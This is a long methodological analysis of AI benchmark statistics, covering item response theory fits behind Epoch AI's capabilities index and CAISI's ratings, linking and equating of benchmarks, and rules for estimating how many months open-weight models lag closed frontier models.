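| 99% | 167.3 | No limit |

Going from 97% to 98% on a benchmark raises a model's estimated capability ten times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The larger increase is justified, but it also magnifies grading errors. On a 100-question test, one misgraded answer would move the capability estimate by 0.2 points for a model at 50% and by two or three points for a model at 98%.

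Under the index's assumptions, scores scatter less near the ceiling, but the capability estimate is still almost three times as uncertain at a score of 97% as at 50%, the same ratio as in the earlier calculation for sampling error.

A perfect score doesn't correspond to any capability value, so the cutoff in step 3 supplies one. On ARC-AGI, changing 100% to 99.9% implies an ECI of 178.3, while a cutoff of 99% would imply 167.3 and one of 99.99% would imply 189.3. In the full fit, the model's other scores reduce this effect but don't remove it. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified the problem two weeks after the new version came out. Analysts who use the index to compare leading models should rerun it with a different cutoff to see whether the gap changes.

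Requiring at least four scores in the informative range limits this kind of error by reducing the influence of the other scores. A score between 10% and 90% on ARC-AGI places a model between about 135 and 156. A score of 99.5% shows only that the model is well above 156, and chance or a wrong answer key can change the exact estimate a lot. If a model had only near-perfect scores, its index would depend mostly on the cutoff and the starting assumptions.

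The rule also tests whether a set of benchmarks is still hard enough. A model at 174 should score about 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark would not count toward the four it needs. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a gentler slope of 0.08, and the model should score about 91%, just above the range that counts. To count, a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would need a difficulty of at least 163.5, while one with WeirdML's slope would need only 146.5. A strong new model can therefore go without an index until testers have run it on enough hard benchmarks.

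### Where the two systems differ

| | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the fit treats as one question | One task | One benchmark |
| Estimates for each question | Difficulty | Difficulty, slope and amount of scatter |
| Weights | Equal for each domain, then for each benchmark within it | More for benchmarks with steep slopes and little scatter |
| Scale | 400 points multiply the odds by ten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
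| Data it needs | Results on every task | Total scores |

Epoch AI's approach can use any published score, so it covers more benchmarks and a longer period. CAISI's approach needs results for individual tasks, so CAISI usually has to run the models itself, but doing so lets it control budgets and software.

Because of this difference, a CAISI point changes the odds by the same factor on every task, whereas ten ECI points multiply the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML.

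A benchmark has a gentler curve than its individual questions because it mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose half of a test's questions have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2. A model with a capability of 0 would score 50%, and a model with a capability of 1 would score 61%. If every question had a difficulty of 0, the second model would score 73%. The slope in Epoch AI's formula therefore mostly reflects how widely a benchmark's questions range in difficulty.

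Both systems' formulas have an upper limit of 100%, so neither corrects for wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a flawless model scores about 95%. On a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, that score implies a capability only 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Uncorrected errors in the keys therefore tend to make the lag look shorter.

### The paper behind the index

Epoch AI's method comes from a paper it wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They used an older, non-Bayesian fit that minimized the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme estimates. Their scale put WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, at 0, GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

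To test whether these capability estimates predict anything beyond benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons, which were not used to produce the estimates. They used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). The same exercise with each of the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data gave a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it had only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get from so few.

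The resulting formula is:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the capability on the paper's scale, and the horizon is evidently in minutes. The formula gives about 181 minutes for GPT-5, while METR measured 137. This error is small compared with the differences between models, since the formula gives less than four minutes for GPT-4.

The check is weaker than it looks from an R² of 0.85. Capability and time horizons have both risen steadily since 2023, so release date alone would probably predict a model's horizon fairly well. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be a better test, and those comparisons matter most for estimating a lag.

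Ho and colleagues also warn that their difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models score well. Most scores on those benchmarks are near zero, on the flat bottom of the curve, so they can't be used to determine its slope. If a model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is about 19 ECI points above the model's capability if the slope is 0.21, but about 49 points above it if the slope is 0.08. As better models arrive, the difficulty estimates change, and so do the capability estimates for models that nobody has retested. An analyst who publishes a lag should therefore record the dates of both the fit and the measurement.

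When Ho and colleagues had several results for one model under different settings, they used the highest. If five settings are equally good and their results differ only by noise, the highest result will on average be more than one standard deviation above the true score. If testers run closed models more often than open-weight ones, this practice will make closed models look slightly better than they are and lengthen the estimated lag.

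### Is there a single ability?

Both systems give each model one number, which would make no sense if skill at mathematics, coding and science were unrelated.

In practice, models that are strong in one skill tend to be strong in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Ho and colleagues' single capability score also predicted individual benchmark scores well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

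However, the errors in those predictions are not random. Anthropic's models scored higher than the paper predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in the same data. One general factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second factor, which was only borderline significant, was higher in models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second factor were all versions of Claude.

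That article offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that raising it improves every skill, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. The explanations predict similar benchmark scores but differ on untested skills. If there is one ability, an open-weight model that catches up on the available tests has probably caught up on untested skills too. If there are many, it may have caught up only on the skills its developer chose to invest in.

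If performance depends even slightly on more than one ability, the order of two leading models can reverse from one domain to another. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, report a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software version of the index, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

Results on single questions are mixed. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found a second ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, but including it hardly improved predictions. The paper compared a fit with one ability to a fit with two, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else, by testing how well each predicted the 5% of answers hidden from both. The two-ability fit did better, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. But the improvement was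 243.6 log-likelihood units over roughly 700,000 hidden answers, so the typical answer became only about 0.03% more probable.

The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is less reassuring. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that ability in each of four subjects correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with overall ability, about what a single ability would produce. But these correlations are partly automatic, because each subject is part of the overall result. When the paper compared subjects directly, the median correlation between models' scores was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in simulations with a single ability. Fewer than 1% of the simulations gave a result as low as the real one.

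A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single ability with four: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, multi-step work with tools, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a one-ability version. Part of the improvement probably comes from including people as test-takers, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

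The extension also has little data to support four abilities. Its table of scores is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs on the same data produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities only under the added assumptions that experts do at least as well as generalists on everything and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human test-takers and 18 older or smaller AI models differently. The assumption about releases is reasonable for filling gaps, but it builds in some of the progress that a lag estimate is supposed to measure.

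No frontier model has been tested on the older question-answering benchmarks that define one of the abilities, because those benchmarks were already close to saturation by 2024. The frontier's estimated position on that ability therefore comes almost entirely from the assumptions of the item response model, and a lag calculated from it would be meaningless.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a compromise that gives each of eight benchmarks its own ability and estimates how strongly those abilities correlate. An analyst can fit the benchmarks one at a time without losing information about their questions, so the method handles scattered data better. It works only if each question draws on just one ability. Many agent tasks would break that condition. For example, attacking software takes both programming skill and knowledge of security.

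For most lag estimates, the practical choice is to estimate a single ability for each model, then subtract each predicted score from the actual one and check the errors by subject. If an open-weight model scores above its prediction on public tests and below it on held-out ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the public tests, and the single estimate will overstate its capability. Epoch AI and Interconnects both see some evidence of such tuning among open-weight developers, so Epoch's index could understate the gap between open-weight and frontier models.

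### Few models, many of them related

A school exam may have thousands of students and fifty questions, but AI evaluations have far more questions than test-takers. CAISI's fits use 35 models and well over a thousand tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects the results. It applies four common fitting methods to data simulated from six widely used benchmarks under 18,000 conditions, so the true capabilities and question difficulties are known. The older methods sometimes could not handle benchmarks of this size. The faster ones could, but their model rankings and estimates of question difficulty could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were clustered or skewed.

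Task difficulty is hard to estimate precisely with few models. Even if all 35 models attempt a task and each has a 50% chance of solving it, the standard error of the task's difficulty is 0.34 log-odds units, or 59 points on CAISI's scale. If only ten attempt it, the standard error is 110 points. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces the effect of these errors on the models' ratings, but not on judgments about single tasks. Estimating a slope for each task as well would be even harder, which is a good reason for CAISI to use the one-parameter model. Even with 114 models, Land and Bikel first estimated one slope for each group of questions, and fitted the individual questions only after fixing the models' capabilities.

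Frontier test data are also unbalanced in the way Jiang and colleagues warn about. Testers concentrate on the latest models, whose capabilities are close together, and few models near the top are available for estimating how hard the hardest tasks are.

Closely related models reduce the effective number of models, because developers release several versions of one model and these tend to solve the same questions. Suppose ten equally capable models attempt a question, and five of them are versions of the same model. Those five solve it, and so does one of the others. The question looks fairly easy with six successes out of ten, but fairly hard if the five versions count as one model, which gives two out of six. The estimated difficulty changes by 1.1 log-odds units, or about 190 points on CAISI's scale.

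The standard error does not reflect this problem because its formula treats the five versions as independent evidence. Before fitting, Land and Bikel chose models so that no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more between their right and wrong answers. An analyst can apply the same filter, then refit several times, leaving out one developer's models each time. If leaving out any one developer shifts the gap between the closed and open frontiers by more than its reported margin of error, that margin is too narrow.

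## Linking old benchmarks to new ones

A fit can put models that took different tests on one scale only if some models took both tests or some questions appear in both. Suppose one group of models took only grade-school word problems, another took only research mathematics, and both averaged 60%. The second group might be far stronger, or the second test might be easier than it looks, and the scores are equally consistent with both explanations.

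Epoch AI explains that such links are scarce because models do not stay long in the range where a benchmark can tell them apart. It says most benchmarks saturate within one to three years.

On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The closed frontier gained 24 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 1.6 a month, so it would cross that range in roughly eight months. CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag was also eight months. At that lag, the open frontier would reach 20% about when the closed frontier reached 80%, so the two would rarely be in that range at the same time, and any comparison would have to rely on older closed models. WeirdML is a better link because its slope is gentler, and crossing the same range would take the closed frontier about 35 points,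 or 22 months.

Older closed models may no longer be available, and a tester with a limited budget usually spends it on the newest releases. Anyone who kept the weights can still run an old open-weight model.

### Equating, linking and vertical scaling

School testing has dealt with this problem for a century. Linking means converting scores on one test into scores on another. Equating is the strictest kind of linking and makes the scores interchangeable. The standard textbook, *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (Kolen and Brennan, 2014), lists the properties of a true equating. Both tests follow the same specifications, and converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score. Test-takers have no reason to prefer either test, and the conversion is the same whichever group the analyst uses to estimate it.

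Few pairs of AI benchmarks are similar enough to equate. Kolen (2025) points out in *Linking and Equating I* that equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. Item response theory does not remove this restriction. *Linking and Equating II* (2025) states that no equating procedure works adequately on tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. Successive editions of the AIME might qualify, since the same kind of problem appears every year. The two versions of ExploitBench probably do not, because the newer one is much harder.

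Vertical scaling is a less strict form of linking that school testers use to put a third-grade test and an eighth-grade test on one scale, so that they can follow a child's growth. The tests differ in content and difficulty by design, and testers don't treat the scores as interchangeable. *Uncommon Measures* (National Research Council, 1999) describes this as a form of calibration, which testers commonly carry out with item response theory.

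The idea goes back to the Binet–Simon intelligence test of 1905, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty for children aged 3 to 13. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) describes how the psychologist Louis Thurstone put all the test's questions on one continuous scale in 1925 and found them "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges". AI benchmarks have the same problem, with many tests at the level of recent models and few at the levels in between.

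Both the ECI and CAISI's ratings are vertical scales. They can show that an open-weight model is about as capable as an older closed one, but not that 60% on one benchmark is equivalent to 85% on another for every model.

Dorans and Holland warn in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000) that when two tests are not equatable, the conversion between them can differ between groups of test-takers. In CAISI's July scores, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and 78.0% on PortBench, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and 60.7%. A conversion table built from OpenAI's models would therefore predict far too high a PortBench score for Opus 4.8. A table built only from closed models could likewise mispredict the scores of open-weight ones.

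### Ways to join two tests

Moses sets out several designs for collecting the data. In the single-group design, the same test-takers sit both tests. Schools using this design worry about fatigue and practice, so they often have half the students take the tests in reverse order. AI models don't need this precaution because a tester can start each run afresh. The difficulty is finding models that score in the informative range on both tests.

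Another design gives two groups different tests that share some questions. The groups can differ in ability, because their results on the shared questions show how large the difference is. This suits a benchmark update that replaces most questions and keeps the rest.

The shared questions have to appear under the same conditions each time. Reading scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of schoolchildren, fell implausibly far between 1984 and 1986. Investigators traced much of the fall to changes in the order of the shared questions and the booklets they appeared in. Kolen and Brennan treat the episode as a lesson about shared questions. Changing the prompt, scaffold or token budget could have the same effect on AI models' scores.

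School testers can also split students at random and give each half a different test. AI evaluators can't do this because there is only one GPT-5 and no large population of similar models.

The last approach puts every result into one table and estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Any model that took two tests helps to link them. A joint fit uses all the evidence, but it can hide a weak link, because the output looks the same whether thirty models connect two tests or only one does. If only one does, any error in that model's results shifts all the estimates on one side of the link relative to those on the other.

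Errors also build up along a chain of links. If each link has an independent error of 2 ECI points, a chain of three has a combined error of about 3.5 points. At the closed frontier's recent pace, that equals about two months of lag.

### A linking by hand

Suppose an analyst has fitted an old set of tests and a new set separately, and four questions appear in both. Each fit has its own zero and its own unit, so the analyst needs a stretch, A, and a shift, B:

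position on old scale = A × position on new scale + B

The mean-sigma method calculates A and B from the difficulties of the shared questions. A is the standard deviation of those difficulties in the old fit divided by their standard deviation in the new fit. B is their mean in the old fit minus A times their mean in the new fit.

In this invented example, an open-weight model took only the new tests and has a capability of 0.8 on the new scale. Each of the last two columns repeats the calculation with one faulty question.

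| | Old fit | New fit | New fit, question 1 misgraded once | New fit, question 4 leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of question 1 | −1 | −2.4 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| Difficulty of question 2 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Difficulty of question 3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Difficulty of question 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.38 | −1.45 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
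| A | | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.80 |
| B | | 2.0 | 1.84 | 3.10 |
| Open-weight model on old scale | | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

With sound questions, A is 1.12 / 0.89 ≈ 1.26 and B is 0.5 − 1.26 × (−1.2) ≈ 2.0. This puts the open-weight model at 1.26 × 0.8 + 2.0 ≈ 3.0 on the old scale. If a closed model tested only on the old benchmarks is at 2.8, the open-weight model has passed it.

Question 1 is nearly saturated. Suppose 50 models with capabilities of about 0.8 attempted it and 48 solved it, which puts its difficulty at −2.4. If the grader had wrongly passed one of the two failures, the recorded count would have been 49 and the estimated difficulty −3.1. That one error would lower the open-weight model's estimated capability from 3.0 to 2.6, putting it behind the closed model. If all 50 had solved the question, it would have no finite difficulty estimate and could not serve as a link.

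Leaked questions cause larger errors. In the last column, the newer models saw question 4 in training and answered it from memory, so it looks one unit easier than it is. This makes the four shared questions seem closer together in difficulty on the new scale. The formula stretches that scale to compensate, which puts the open-weight model at 4.5. Leaked shared questions make new models look too strong compared with old ones, so an open-weight model seems to have passed closed models that it still trails.

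Testers look for such questions by converting each new difficulty to the old scale and comparing it with the original. They call a change in a shared question's difficulty item drift, or anchor drift when it affects the link. Here the converted difficulties are −1.2, 0.2, 1.7 and 1.3, against original values of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Question 3 now appears harder than question 4, which suggests that at least one of them has drifted. Dropping question 4 puts the open-weight model back at 3.0, but dropping question 1, 2 or 3 instead gives 5.6, 4.5 or 5.7, respectively. With only four shared questions, testers can see that something is wrong but cannot confidently identify which question drifted.

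If all four questions had leaked equally, the comparison would not detect the leak. Every difficulty would fall by one unit, so the questions would still line up perfectly, and the open-weight model would be placed at 4.25. Detecting the error would require questions that the newer models cannot have seen.

CAISI uses a one-parameter model with a fixed unit, so linking two fits requires only the shift. This makes the link less sensitive to a bad question. With A held at 1, the misgraded answer moves the open-weight model by about 0.2 units instead of 0.4, and the leak moves it by 0.25 instead of 1.5. But if the two fits have different units, as in this example, holding A at 1 puts the model at 2.5 instead of the correct 3.0.

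Old benchmarks can still provide good links if the analyst chooses questions individually. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology tests and found that many tasks no longer gave any information, while a harder group still separated the models. Those harder tasks make better links, provided they have not leaked.

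### How the two systems link

The ECI links its benchmarks through one joint fit, which relies on models tested on several of them. Epoch AI uses only scores in the fit, not release dates or training budgets, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so the fit sets the average benchmark difficulty to zero and the typical slope to one. Epoch AI then rescales the results to put the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150.

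These two models set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius, but their labels alone don't link any tests. Choosing two other models would change every number without changing the order of the models or the relative size of the gaps.

Epoch AI has assigned a score of 150 to two different settings of GPT-5. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it gave that score to GPT-5 at medium effort, but the table in its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives exactly 150.00 to GPT-5 at high effort. If high effort were worth one extra point, moving the 150 from medium to high would shrink every distance on the scale by about 5%. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that the calibration points may change again. Since refits also shift old scores, an analyst should take all the values for one lag estimate from the same fit.

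Two indexes built with the same method can still have different scales. Anthropic adapted the code behind Epoch AI's index and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

CAISI keeps retired benchmarks in its fit. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 lists six retired benchmarks alongside the nine current ones: Cybench and CVE-Bench for cyber, Breakpoint for software, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU Pro and MMMLU for science. Models from the middle of the series connect the two sets. If CAISI weighted retired and current tests equally, as its description of the May fit suggests, the three retired science tests made up three fifths of the science weight.

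The list has no retired mathematics tests, and the three current ones are saturated. A mathematics-only scale would therefore do very little to separate the leading models or connect them to later ones. The overall fit avoids this problem by also using results on software and cyber tasks to determine each model's position, which is valid only to the extent that each model has a single capability, as the fit assumes.

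### The objection to the spacing of the scale

Epoch AI's FAQ describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, the essay cited earlier for its objection to log-odds as a unit, Lewis (2026) denies that any existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size.

To estimate how far apart two models are from their scores, an analyst must assume a shape for the relation between capability and score. On a logistic curve, going from 85% to 95% takes three times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains are equal. The data barely favor either shape. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both and got almost the same fit, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

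Lewis also argues that benchmarks depend on the models they measure, because people write new tests to separate current and near-future models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark became sharper over a narrower range, the series could still look like steady progress. A fit can distinguish this from real steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, whether it tests chess puzzles or software tasks. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. School testers have faced the same problem in vertical scaling, where the choice of method can make children's growth appear to speed up or slow down.

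Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Reasoning models arrived a few months later, as did many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis suggests that the new tests shifted the scale toward the skills in which the new models were improving fastest, which would exaggerate the speed-up. In support, Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

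Lewis accepts that this evidence is suggestive at best. A correct scale would also show steeper benchmarks if test-makers had started writing sharper tests, and some old benchmarks may look shallow because their scores sit near the ceiling. The speed-up itself is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time. METR's time horizons show a similar bend, but Lewis notes that METR's suite shifts from very short tasks to longer ones at the same point, so the bend may not be independent confirmation.

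### Why a lag needs only the order

Moses recounts a distinction that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew in 1946 between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any change that preserves order. An interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, keeps its meaning only if it is shifted or stretched uniformly. A lag can be measured with an ordinal scale because it depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, but a capability gap requires an interval scale.

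The claim is easy to test on invented releases. The first scale below resembles the ECI. The second doubles with every five points on the first, which is roughly how Epoch AI related the index to METR's time horizons when it launched the index. The third compresses the upper part of the first.

| Date | Release | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed model A | 130 | 1 | 0 |
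| 1 May | Closed model B | 140 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 July | Open-weight model P | 130 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 September | Closed model C | 150 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 November | Open-weight model Q | 140 | 4 | 10 |
| | Capability gap in July | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| | Capability gap in November | 10 | 12 | 5 |

Between July and November, the capability gap stayed the same on the first scale, quadrupled on the second and halved on the third. On all three scales, P matched A and Q matched B, each after six months.

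The protection weakens once the analyst fills in values between models. Suppose Q had scored 145 on the first scale, halfway between B and C. The order of the models shows only that Q's lag in November is between two months, counting from C, and six, counting from B. A straight line between B and C on the first scale gives a lag of four months. On the second scale, Q would be at 8, a third of the way from B's 4 to C's 16, and the same method gives 4.7 months.

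Trend lines have the same weakness. CAISI draws straight lines through the American and Chinese frontiers, and the horizontal distance between them depends on how the scale is spaced. The claim that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5 depends much less on that spacing. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier critique, recommends tracking specific milestones instead of one number. Comparing the dates when each group passes a milestone also gives a lag without requiring units of capability.

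An order-preserving change to a finished scale leaves the ranking intact, but changing the assumed curve before the fit may not. Suppose a closed model scored 95% on an old test and an open-weight model scored 45% on a new one. One other model took both, scoring 70% and 15%, and the tests have equal slopes. With a logistic curve, the closed model ranks higher, at 2.1 units above the linking model compared with 1.5 for the open-weight model. With a straight line, the open-weight model ranks higher, at 30 points above the linking model compared with 25 for the closed model. Lewis expects the choice of curve to leave the broad order of the ECI intact, which seems right, but it could still reverse close pairs that share few tests. Running both models on the same test is a more reliable way to rank them than any choice of curve.

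### When a new mix of tests changes the order

Comparing only the order of models' scores does not solve the problem of a changing mix of tests, because a new mix can change which model is ahead. Suppose capability has two parts, knowledge and reasoning. A closed model has 3 units of knowledge and 1 of reasoning, and an open-weight model released six months later has 1.5 and 2. If the suite weights both parts equally, the closed model leads by 2 to 1.75, and the open-weight model has not yet caught up. If reasoning gets three quarters of the weight, the open-weight model leads by 1.88 to 1.5, and the lag at the closed model's level is six months. The open-weight model leads whenever reasoning has more than 60% of the weight. Stretching the scale cannot reverse this, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

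Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but loses to it on PortBench, and both margins are too large to be due to chance. A software index that switched from SWE-Bench Verified to the newer PortBench would reverse their order. People and AI models differ even more in their strengths, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives this as the reason for abandoning a single scale.

The ECI can also tilt toward some skills by accident. It treats each benchmark as one question, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If developers publish six new coding tests and one new vision test, the index moves toward coding.

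Large differences in average score are harder to reverse by changing the domain weights. In CAISI's May results, V4 Pro is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 only in science and mathematics, which together carried 40% of the weight. They would need to carry about 90% before V4 Pro's average overtook Opus 4.6's, so the order should hold under any reasonable weighting.

Some pairs of models keep the same order however their shared tests are weighted, because one model matches or beats the other on every test. GPT-5.5 matched or beat V4 Pro on all nine of CAISI's tests, and V4 Pro matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests run on both, although several of the margins over GPT-5.4 mini are small enough to be chance. Estimating the lag from such pairs is safer than estimating it from an index, and the published score tables are enough to identify them.

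Where no such pair exists, the analyst can refit the scale with each domain's weight fixed in advance, then again using only benchmarks that existed before each model came out. If the open-weight model passes the same closed models each time, the tilt does not matter for that lag. If not, the analyst should report a range or a separate lag for each domain. The right mix of domains depends on the use. A shift toward multi-step software work would distort a measure of general knowledge, but it might make the scale more relevant to someone worried about automated hacking.

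## Turning a difference in capability into months

Calculating a lag in months requires only the models' capability ranking and release dates. But an open-weight model rarely matches a closed model's capability exactly, so the analyst has to choose which closed model's release date to count from. Analysts have used four main rules for this, which can give lags several months apart for the same model.

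### Four rules

1. **First crossing.** Find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model, and count the time between the two releases.
2. **Closest match.** Find the closed model whose results the open-weight model most resembles, and count from that release. CAISI did this when it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.
3. **Thresholds.** Fix a series of scores on a benchmark, such as every fifth percentage point. Start a clock when the first closed model passes a score and stop it when the first open-weight model does. The lag is the average of the clocks.
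4. **Division.** Subtract the open-weight model's capability from that of the closed frontier on the same day, then divide by the frontier's rate of gain. At 14 ECI points a year, a gap of seven points is a lag of six months.

### Kimi K2.6 under the first two rules

Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI's table from May puts it at 151.60 ECI points. These are the closed models around it:

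| Closed model | Release | ECI | Led the index at release | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Yes | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | Yes | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | Yes | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 150.94 | No | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 152.58 | No | 2.0 |

The first-crossing rule picks Gemini 3 Pro and gives a lag of 5.0 months.

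The closest match to K2.6 depends on which closed models the analyst includes. Between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 is slightly closer, which gives a lag of 8.4 months. GPT-5 Pro, the only other model to lead the index between those two, is closer still and gives 6.4 months. If the analyst includes models that never led the index, the closest match is Gemini 3 Flash and the lag is 4.1 months. The 90% range around each of these scores is about 11 points wide, which is too wide to determine which model K2.6 most resembles.

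The first-crossing rule avoids that choice, but the lag it gives can jump. The closed frontier gained only 0.2 points between August and mid-November 2025, then more than three points in one day. Every open-weight model that scores between 150.22 and 153.45 therefore gets the same date, 18 November. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, the rule would have counted from GPT-5, and the lag would have been 3.4 months longer.

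Refitting the index can also change the estimated lag. In Epoch AI's table with data from 1 September 2026, K2.6 is at 151.00, with GPT-5 Pro 0.71 points away and Gemini 3 Flash 0.73. GPT-5 Pro therefore replaces Gemini 3 Flash as the closest closed model, and the lag rises from 4.1 months to 6.4. The first crossing is still Gemini 3 Pro.

A safer practice is to report the dates of the closed frontier models that score just above and just below the open model. For K2.6, that gives a lag of 5.0 to 6.4 months. Kimi K3, at 157.33 in the September table, falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 reported the same range for K3 on Epoch AI's index. The K3 figures count from 16 July, when Moonshot announced the model, and would be 11 days longer if counted from the promised release date for the weights.

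### Dividing by the frontier's pace

The division rule needs a rate of progress. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 models that led the index between September 2024 and June 2026, all of them reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier, non-reasoning models.

On the day K2.6 came out, the closed frontier was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55 in the September table. K2.6 trailed it by 7.55 points, or 6.5 months at 14 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.71, and the same calculation gave 9.2 months, while the first-crossing lag grew by only three days.

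Measuring from the trend line instead of the latest release removes the jump. The line stood at about 160.0 on 20 April, nine points above K2.6, which gives a lag of 7.7 months. This is longer than the first-crossing lag of 5.0 months because the actual frontier was below the line in autumn 2025. Just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the line was at 154 and the best model was at 150.3.

The rate is uncertain. At 6 points a year, the gap of 7.55 points would be a lag of 15 months. At the roughly 19 points a year that Claude Fable 5.2's score implies, it would be 4.8 months, although that score comes from the newer, Bayesian version of the index. An analyst who uses this rule should give the rate and the period it covers.

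Mozilla's September 2026 figures show that the choice of rate also depends on the question. Mozilla fitted METR's time horizons and put the lag at about 4.4 months, equivalent to closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. The closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months:

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months = 0.8 × 5.5 months = 4.4 months

The open-weight models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would cover the same distance in 3.1 months. The closed models' rate is the one to use for estimating how long ago closed models were at the open-weight models' current level, while the open-weight rate estimates how long open-weight models will take to reach the closed models' current level, if their pace holds. METR has tested few open-weight models, so the 3.9-month figure rests on little data.

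### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch plots the closed and open frontiers on the index, measures the horizontal distance between the two lines at each level, and averages those distances. The average is 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average vertical gap is 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

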